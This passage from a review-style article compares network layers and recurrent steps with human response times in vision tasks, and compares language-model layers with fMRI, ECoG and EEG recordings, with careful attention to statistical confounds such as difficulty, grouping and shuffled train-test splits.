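On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.11$). With three images to choose from, guessing is right 33% of the time, so these scores correspond to about 89% and 86% correct. DINOv2, the image network that supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5%. Part of the gap between the two networks may come from the scoring method, because the researchers scored DINOv2 by the similarity of its hidden states and VGGT by its confidence.

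The comparison with response times used a different readout from the confidence-based one that gave 83.0% accuracy. At each of 24 layers, the researchers measured how similar the hidden states for the three images were and chose the least similar image. The solution layer is the earliest layer from which this choice stays correct through the last layer. VGGT's confidence can identify the odd object on a trial where the similarity readout fails, and such a trial has no solution layer. The layer count also starts after DINOv2 has processed the images, so it leaves out a large part of the computation.

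### Why one correlation is 0.80 and the other 0.16

Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into groups by solution layer and averaged the human response times in each group. The correlation between layer and average time was 0.80. Response times rose by about 31 milliseconds per layer, and the group averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16.

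The two figures differ in more than the control. The statistics reported with the first imply 19 groups, while the $p$-value reported with the second implies about 1,550 data points, presumably single sets of images. Averaging removes most of the variation between image sets with the same solution layer, so it raises the correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If the correlation over single sets is $r$ and each group contains $k$ sets, the correlation over equal groups is roughly

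$$r_{\text{groups}} = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}.$$

With $r = 0.16$ and $k = 1{,}550/19 \approx 82$, this gives 0.83. Grouping alone could therefore explain the whole difference between 0.16 and 0.80, and controlling for confidence may have changed little. Comparing 0.16 with the correlation over the same single sets without the control would show how much the control changed.

The higher figure supports the claim that people take longer, on average, on trials with later solution layers. It is weak evidence of how well the solution layer predicts the response to a particular set of images. The lower figure, a correlation of 0.16, is a better guide to that, and it corresponds to about 2.5% of the variance left after the control. The same caution applies to the model's confidence, because its correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy was also calculated over groups, in this case 30.

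The model's confidence is also a weak control for difficulty, because it measures how hard a trial is for the model rather than for people. The proportion of people who got each trial right would be a more direct measure. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match with response times may arise because the task makes the same demands on people and the model, rather than because both solve it the same way. They also point out that people move their eyes between the images and gather information as they go, whereas VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

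### Networks that run in steps

A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly, each time using their earlier results. It can stop after any number of steps, so the number of steps is closer to a response time than anything in a single forward pass. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) ran recurrent image classifiers until the classifiers' confidence reached a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the answers slower but more accurate.

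Drift-diffusion models, which psychologists have long used to explain response times, also have this kind of threshold. In these models, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold and triggers a response. But they don't take images as input, and researchers usually fit them to the response times they are meant to explain.

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, used no human response times in training. Their network estimates its own uncertainty $\epsilon(t)$ at every step, and their measure is the total over all $T$ steps:

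$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose the network's uncertainty about one picture is 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over four steps, and about another is 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The totals are 1.8 and 3.0, so people should respond more slowly to the second picture. The network runs all four steps for both pictures, so the total describes how long it stays uncertain, not when it stops.

The measure's correlation with human response times was 0.31 for deciding whether two dots lie on the same object, 0.31 for predicting which basket a falling ball will land in, and 0.19 for telling natural scenes from man-made ones. These correlations are modest, but the measure also increased when Goetschalckx and colleagues moved the dots further apart, or placed them in a narrow part of the object or on a curved path. The network's activity started at the dots and gradually filled the object. Psychologists think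 people's attention spreads through an object in a similar way, so this gradual spread is a candidate for a process that the network and people share.

In mazes, the network stayed uncertain for longer when the path between two marked places was longer ($r = 0.84$), and earlier experiments had found that people also take longer on longer paths. But people take longer when the path has more T-junctions too, and the network showed no such effect. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network can explore many branches at once, which a person may not be able to do. Comparing overall correlations could easily have missed this difference.

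They left transformers out of the study, partly because transformers have no dynamics from which to derive a response time. Hu and colleagues treat the sequence of layers as such dynamics. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since running one layer ten times is similar to running ten layers once if the ten layers have the same weights, but the layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights.

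### Answering at a beep

People who can choose when to respond usually spend longer on harder items, so their slow responses can be less accurate than their fast ones, even if extra time helps on every item. Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* by telling people when to answer. Their 148 participants sorted photographs into 16 categories and had to click at a beep, which came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The delay was the same for every trial in a block, so hard pictures got no more time than easy ones.

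Human accuracy rose gradually with the delay. The researchers compared this rise with the outputs of several networks that can answer at five points in their computation:

- A recurrent network answered after each cycle.
- Two networks with early exits, MSDNet and SCAN, answered at successive depths. SCAN's fifth answer combined the other four.
- A cascaded network passed on partial results from all its blocks of layers at every step, so later steps refined earlier answers.

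The cascaded network matched the human curves best, and the recurrent one did worst overall. This was surprising because many researchers prefer recurrent networks as models of human vision. The cascaded network was also the only type whose accuracy on the 16 categories at different times correlated above 0.5 with human accuracy.

A simplified version of the cascaded network, with no parallel processing, also fit the human curves closely. It produced each answer by applying the final classifier after a certain number of blocks, which is an ordinary readout at successive depths. Depth can therefore reproduce the average benefit of extra time without recurrence.

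Training may be the reason. In both versions, the target for each early answer depended on the later ones. Subramanian and colleagues point out that this allows more error in fast predictions and so encourages gradual improvement. The other networks were not trained this way. Training all the networks with the same loss would show how much the architecture matters.

None of the networks fully matched people. The cascaded networks did about as well as people on clear pictures, but with noise or blur their best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of what people achieved without a time limit. People's best accuracy under time limits never fell below 40% of that level. A network step has no natural length in milliseconds, so the researchers simply paired the five steps with the five delays.

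Time could also correspond to repeated forward passes. Subramanian and colleagues describe RTNet, which draws slightly different weights for each pass and adds up the evidence until one answer reaches a threshold. In a study of handwritten digits in which each model determined its own response time, RTNet matched human accuracy and response times better than the cascaded network did.

### Trading layers for steps

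Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, built networks that could exchange depth for time. Each had up to six layers, 48 channels per layer and five recurrent steps, and training charged a price for using them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_{\text{breadth}} + \lambda_d \mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} + \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}.$$

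The network gives an answer at every step and combines these answers using weights $w_t$ that depend on the picture. Its measure of time is the weighted average step, $\sum_t w_t\,t$. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first three steps give 1.4. This average measures how much the final answer relies on later steps. Like the measure from Goetschalckx and colleagues, it isn't a stopping time, because the network runs all five steps.

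Layers and time steps could partly replace each other. Among networks with at least 70% accuracy, the most efficient ones used two to six layers and 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. A heavy penalty on time lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85% when breadth and depth had no penalty, but from 54% to 38% when their penalties were highest. Shallow and deep networks tended to get different pictures wrong, while the penalty on time had little effect on which pictures a network got wrong. Depth and time may therefore not be interchangeable for individual pictures, even where they are for overall accuracy, and a comparison with human response times depends on individual pictures.

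Butkus and colleagues then compared the time the networks used with human response times for 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They averaged across 100 networks with no penalty on breadth or depth, and found a rank correlation of 0.30. Both people and networks were fastest on cars and slowest on deer, but the networks were slow on horses, which people recognised quickly.

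### Is it only difficulty?

Suppose that difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with the layer at which a network settles and 0.6 with human response time, and that nothing else connects the two. Layer and response time will then have a correlation of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30,$$

which is about as high as any of the single-item correlations with human response times above. A foggy photograph could slow people because they have to look for longer, and delay a network's answer for an entirely different reason.

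The usual remedy is to control for a measure of difficulty $E$. With $D$ for the network's depth or time and $T$ for human response time, the partial correlation is

$$r_{DT\cdot E} = \frac{r_{DT} - r_{DE}\,r_{TE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DE}^2)(1-r_{TE}^2)}}.$$

Butkus and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the label. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.156 with the network's time and 0.565 with people's response time. Controlling for it lowered the correlation between the two times only from 0.299 to 0.258. Measuring difficulty by the share of people who chose the right label gave almost the same result.

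A control of this kind is only as good as its measure of difficulty. If $E$ in the invented example had a correlation of 0.7 with true difficulty, its correlations with layer and response time would be 0.35 and 0.42. The partial correlation would then still be 0.18, even though true difficulty fully explains the correlation between layer and response time. Butkus and colleagues also looked only at the 3,565 pictures that every participant labelled the same way, and still found a correlation of 0.21. They write that these pictures have no variation in difficulty that could produce the correlation. That claim is too strong, because people can agree on a label and still take longer to recognise some pictures than others.

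Their figures allow another check that doesn't require a precise measure of difficulty. If a single factor explained all three correlations, its squared correlation with response time would have to be

$$\frac{r_{DT}\,r_{TE}}{r_{DE}} = \frac{0.299 \times 0.565}{0.156} = 1.08.$$

A squared correlation can't exceed 1. Sampling error could bring the figure slightly below 1, but response time would then have to measure difficulty almost perfectly. That is implausible, because participants also had to find the right label among ten around the picture and click on it. The calculation is only approximate, because it treats rank correlations as if the relationships were linear, but it suggests that one general kind of difficulty isn't enough.

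Several features of an image, such as a small or faint object, could slow both people and networks without causing anyone to choose the wrong label. Differences between categories could also contribute to the correlation, since both people and networks classified cars quickly and deer slowly. Calculating the correlation within each category would remove that influence.

The beep experiment handles difficulty differently, by not letting people spend longer on hard pictures. But it compares average accuracy at each delay and doesn't test whether the pictures that require more layers in a network also take people longer.

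The most informative test is to vary the number of steps a problem requires and see whether people and networks respond alike, as Goetschalckx and colleagues did with longer paths and extra junctions. In the closest existing test of depth in ordinary language models, Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did not use more of its depth on mathematics problems and factual questions with more steps. People probably take longer when there are more steps, and if they do, depth as measured there would not predict how long they take.

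## Which layers best predict brain activity?

In language models, layers near the middle of the network usually predict brain recordings best. In image classifiers, the best layer depends on the brain area, with early layers matching early visual areas. But features as simple as a word's position in its sentence can produce much of a language model's fit, so a good match is weak evidence that a layer and a brain area process language in the same way.

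### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts brain signals from a network's hidden states. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, built such models for three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. For each layer of a language model, they did the following:

1. Run the stories' text through the model, giving each word at least 256 tokens of context, and save the layer's hidden states.
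2. Resample the hidden states to the scanner's slower rate.
3. Combine the hidden states from one to four scans earlier, because blood oxygen responds to a word with a delay.
4. Fit a separate regression for each of roughly 90,000 voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that the scanner measures.
5. Predict the responses to stories that the regression has not seen, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

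The regression is usually ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If $y_t$ is a voxel's response at time $t$ and $x_t$ the combined hidden states, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w \cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is necessary because there are so many weights. Pythia-6.9B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so the four delays give 16,384 weights per voxel, or about 1.5 billion for one person's brain.

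An encoding model fits all its weights to the brain recordings and, unlike a lens, does not turn the hidden state into word predictions. It is like a probe trained on brain signals instead of labels, so it too can use anything in the hidden state that varies with the signal. It uses the whole hidden state, whereas the N400 results described earlier used only one surprisal value per word.

Even a perfect model could not predict a recording exactly, because the brain's response to the same story varies from one hearing to the next. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could expect. If each recording is a fixed response plus independent noise, and two recordings of the same story have a correlation of $\rho$, then a perfect prediction of the fixed response has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with either one. Dividing a model's correlation $r$ by this ceiling gives

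$$r_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, the ceiling is 0.5, so a model with $r = 0.3$ reaches 60% of the ceiling and explains 36% of the explainable variance. Averaging ten recordings of the story would raise the ceiling to about 0.88. Many studies, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, report $r$ without dividing it by the ceiling. This matters little when comparing layers on the same signal, because they all have the same ceiling, but it makes comparisons between studies or brain areas unreliable.

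### From visual cortex to language

Researchers first found an orderly match between layers and brain areas in studies of vision. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that the top layer of an image network best predicted neurons in a late visual area of monkeys, while an intermediate layer best predicted an earlier area. In 2015, Güçlü and van Gerven used fMRI to find a similar order in people.

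A layer's match to a visual area can be less specific than it looks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* applies a stricter test, in which a layer that matches one visual area must also resemble the other areas to the same degree as that area does. These patterns of resemblance between areas were very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

For language, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) and Caucheteux and King (2022) found that the fit to brain activity rises towards the middle layers and then falls. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) note that this holds at least when the model has more than about 15 words of context. Caucheteux and King's samples were large for this kind of research, with about 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

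The most cited study, by Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, using each model's best layer. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, explained 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

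In later work on six language models, Cheng and colleagues found that the layer that best predicts brain activity lies between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so this result suggests that next-word prediction does not explain the match with brain activity.

### Building abstractions, then predicting

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) explains the middle peak by dividing the network's work into two phases. The earlier layers build up abstract features of the text, such as its grammar and meaning. The later layers turn these features into a prediction of the next word and discard some of the information that matched the brain. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the fit to fMRI peaked at layer 17, where next-word predictions read with the tuned lens also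 began to improve sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

They measured how rich a layer's features are by its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a hidden state among the others. For example, points along a coiled wire occupy three-dimensional space but have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one.

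Across the layers of the six language models in the 2026 study, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fit to fMRI data. The correlation for surprisal was −0.63. A correlation of −1 would mean that layers better at predicting the next word always fit the fMRI data better. With electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain, the correlations were 0.83 for intrinsic dimension and −0.31 for surprisal.

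This comparison puts surprisal at a disadvantage because surprisal falls steadily to the last layer, so any measure that peaks in the middle would match the brain results better. Changes during training are more convincing evidence. In Pythia-6.9B, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension shifted during training and settled at layer 13, which was also the best layer for predicting fMRI. Cheng and colleagues also trained one layer of a speech model to predict fMRI better. Its intrinsic dimension increased, and probes could recover more information about meaning from it. They did not test whether making a layer more abstract would improve its fit.

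Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did not find the link with intrinsic dimension in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They compared a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT with fMRI data from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Middle layers fitted the brain data best overall (the paper calls this profile U-shaped, though it would be an inverted U), but intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10. In most brain regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly, and the best-fitting layers did not progress in order from early ones in sensory areas to late ones elsewhere. Static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, fitted at least as well as BERT's last layer.

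The amount of context may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues gave the model only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which leaves little context for the deeper layers to process. The correlations were also very low, at most 0.038 on average in any large brain network, so real differences between layers would have been hard to detect.

### Do deeper layers match later brain activity?

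fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a single word, but ECoG is fast enough. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used recordings from nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons and listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers reduced each hidden state of GPT2-XL to 50 numbers. For every electrode and layer, they then fitted separate regressions at 161 delays, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after.

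On average, layer 22 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers gave the best fit in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. But deeper layers fitted best at later delays, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and delay. The correlation was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. In the temporal pole, the first layer's fit peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer's about 400 milliseconds after. Near the auditory cortex, the layers peaked in no clear order. The main analysis covered words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly. The pattern also held for words it had not predicted, and for Llama 2.

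The reported $p$-value for Broca's area, below $10^{-12}$, assumes that the 48 layers are independent, although neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. A further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients provides better evidence, and it also found the effect. However, only seven patients had electrodes in the chosen areas, and the temporal pole had six electrodes.

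A simpler explanation is that early layers mainly represent the previous word and late layers the word the model is about to predict, which the listener hears later. The podcast has about 5,000 words, or one every 0.36 seconds, so this could produce delays of roughly the right size. Goldstein and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the middle layers with linear mixtures of the first and last layers. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order in time than the mixtures did. This rules out a linear blend of the two words, but the network could still move from one word to the next non-linearly, which the test would not detect.

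### Words and passages in silent reading

In October 2026, Marquardt and colleagues trained decoders to predict the hidden states of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, from EEG, instead of predicting brain activity from hidden states. They used 51 hours of recordings from one person who read stories and articles silently, one word at a time. For each word, each decoder received half a second of EEG from 19 electrodes and tried to match it to that word's hidden state at one layer.

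To test whether the decoder recognised words, the researchers checked how often the right word was among its top ten choices from the same stretch of text. The decoder beat chance by 10.1 percentage points with the input embedding, 11.8 with layer 1 and 7.6 with the last layer. The researchers then added words from other passages to the choices and replaced each prediction with the prediction for a random word from the same recording run. Any remaining advantage over chance had to come from recognising the passage, and it grew from 1.0 points with the input embedding to 7.2 with the last layer.

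The decoder could have recognised the day's recording conditions instead of the text. To test this, the researchers also swapped in predictions from nearby passages, some recorded in the same session and some in another. Predictions from another session kept about three quarters as much of the advantage as those from the same session, which suggests that most of the advantage depends on the text.

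The early peak is consistent with the middle peak in fMRI. Words are easiest to tell apart where the hidden state still mostly represents the current word, whereas an fMRI signal mixes the responses to several words and their context. The decoding results come from one reader. The percentages are also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the final version of each decoder using the same data they report.

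### How much of the fit comes from language?

Brain signals change slowly, so two recordings made close together in time are similar whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled their data before splitting them, so one sentence of a passage could be in the training data and the next in the test data. A regression can then score well even if its inputs only indicate which passage a sentence came from.

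Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a model that uses only the position of each moment in a passage, not the words. It gives nearby moments in a passage similar vectors and different passages unrelated ones. With shuffled train-test splits, it predicted all three sets of brain recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, its score fell to zero, because its vectors for those passages were unrelated to the ones it was trained on. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

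They then measured how much of GPT2-XL's fit a simple model $B$ could account for. If $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on held-out data, this is

$$1 - \frac{R^2_{B+\text{GPT2-XL}} - R^2_B}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}.$$

If the simple model explains 2.8% of the variance, GPT2-XL 3.2% and both together 3.6%, then GPT2-XL adds 0.8 percentage points to the simple model. The simple model therefore accounts for 1 − 0.8/3.2 = 75% of GPT2-XL's fit. The table gives the results for shared timing when the data are shuffled, and for position and word rate (the number of words in each recording sample) when whole passages, sentences or stories are held out.

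| Recordings | Accounted for by shared timing, shuffled | Accounted for by position and word rate, held out whole | Best layers, shuffled | Best layers, held out whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI, 10 people | Over 80% | Over 85%* | Early and late | Middle |
| Sentences, ECoG, 5 people | Over 50% | Over 80% | Later middle | Early middle |
| Stories, fMRI, 5 people | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Later middle | Early |

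*Including static word vectors.

How researchers split the data can therefore reverse the ranking of layers. For the passages, the middle layers do best only with the correct split. When Hadidi and colleagues used the correct split and left out static word vectors, they also no longer found a correlation between how well models predict the next word and how well they fit brain activity.

Untrained networks had fitted these recordings surprisingly well, and some researchers concluded that the transformer design itself was brain-like. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the untrained GPT2-XL's fit in all three sets. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* how a random network can carry information about both. Its position vectors, though random, are the same for every text, so sentences at the same place in a passage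 get similar hidden states. Its feed-forward blocks also tend to produce outputs with a positive average, so summing the hidden states of a sentence's tokens gives a larger total for longer sentences.

These figures measure overlap, so they don't show that the brain was responding to position itself. In the ECoG sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier research linked this rise to readers building up the sentence's meaning. Position could predict the recordings because it tracks how much of the meaning the reader has put together.

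Vector size is a less serious problem for comparing layers, because all layers of a transformer have hidden states of the same length, but it could still inflate every layer's score. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving each word a random vector and expanding it to between 128 and 2,048 numbers. The correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04, while the best language-model layers exceeded 0.1. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between hidden states and fMRI remained after the number of dimensions was reduced, and that they were specific to models trained on human language.

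Nastase (2025), reviewing an earlier draft of the Hadidi paper in *Open reviews*, accepted the criticism of shuffled data but warned against applying it to the whole field. Nastase, who also worked on the ECoG timing study, pointed out that the three sets of recordings are small and unusual, and that Caucheteux and King had kept neighbouring data together. The published paper similarly reports that only one of 28 language studies using other recordings had shuffled its data.

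The middle-layer result therefore doesn't depend on shuffling, but position could still affect it. Hadidi and colleagues found that few studies control for position, even though earlier work had detected a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where language models might have a much larger advantage over simple features.
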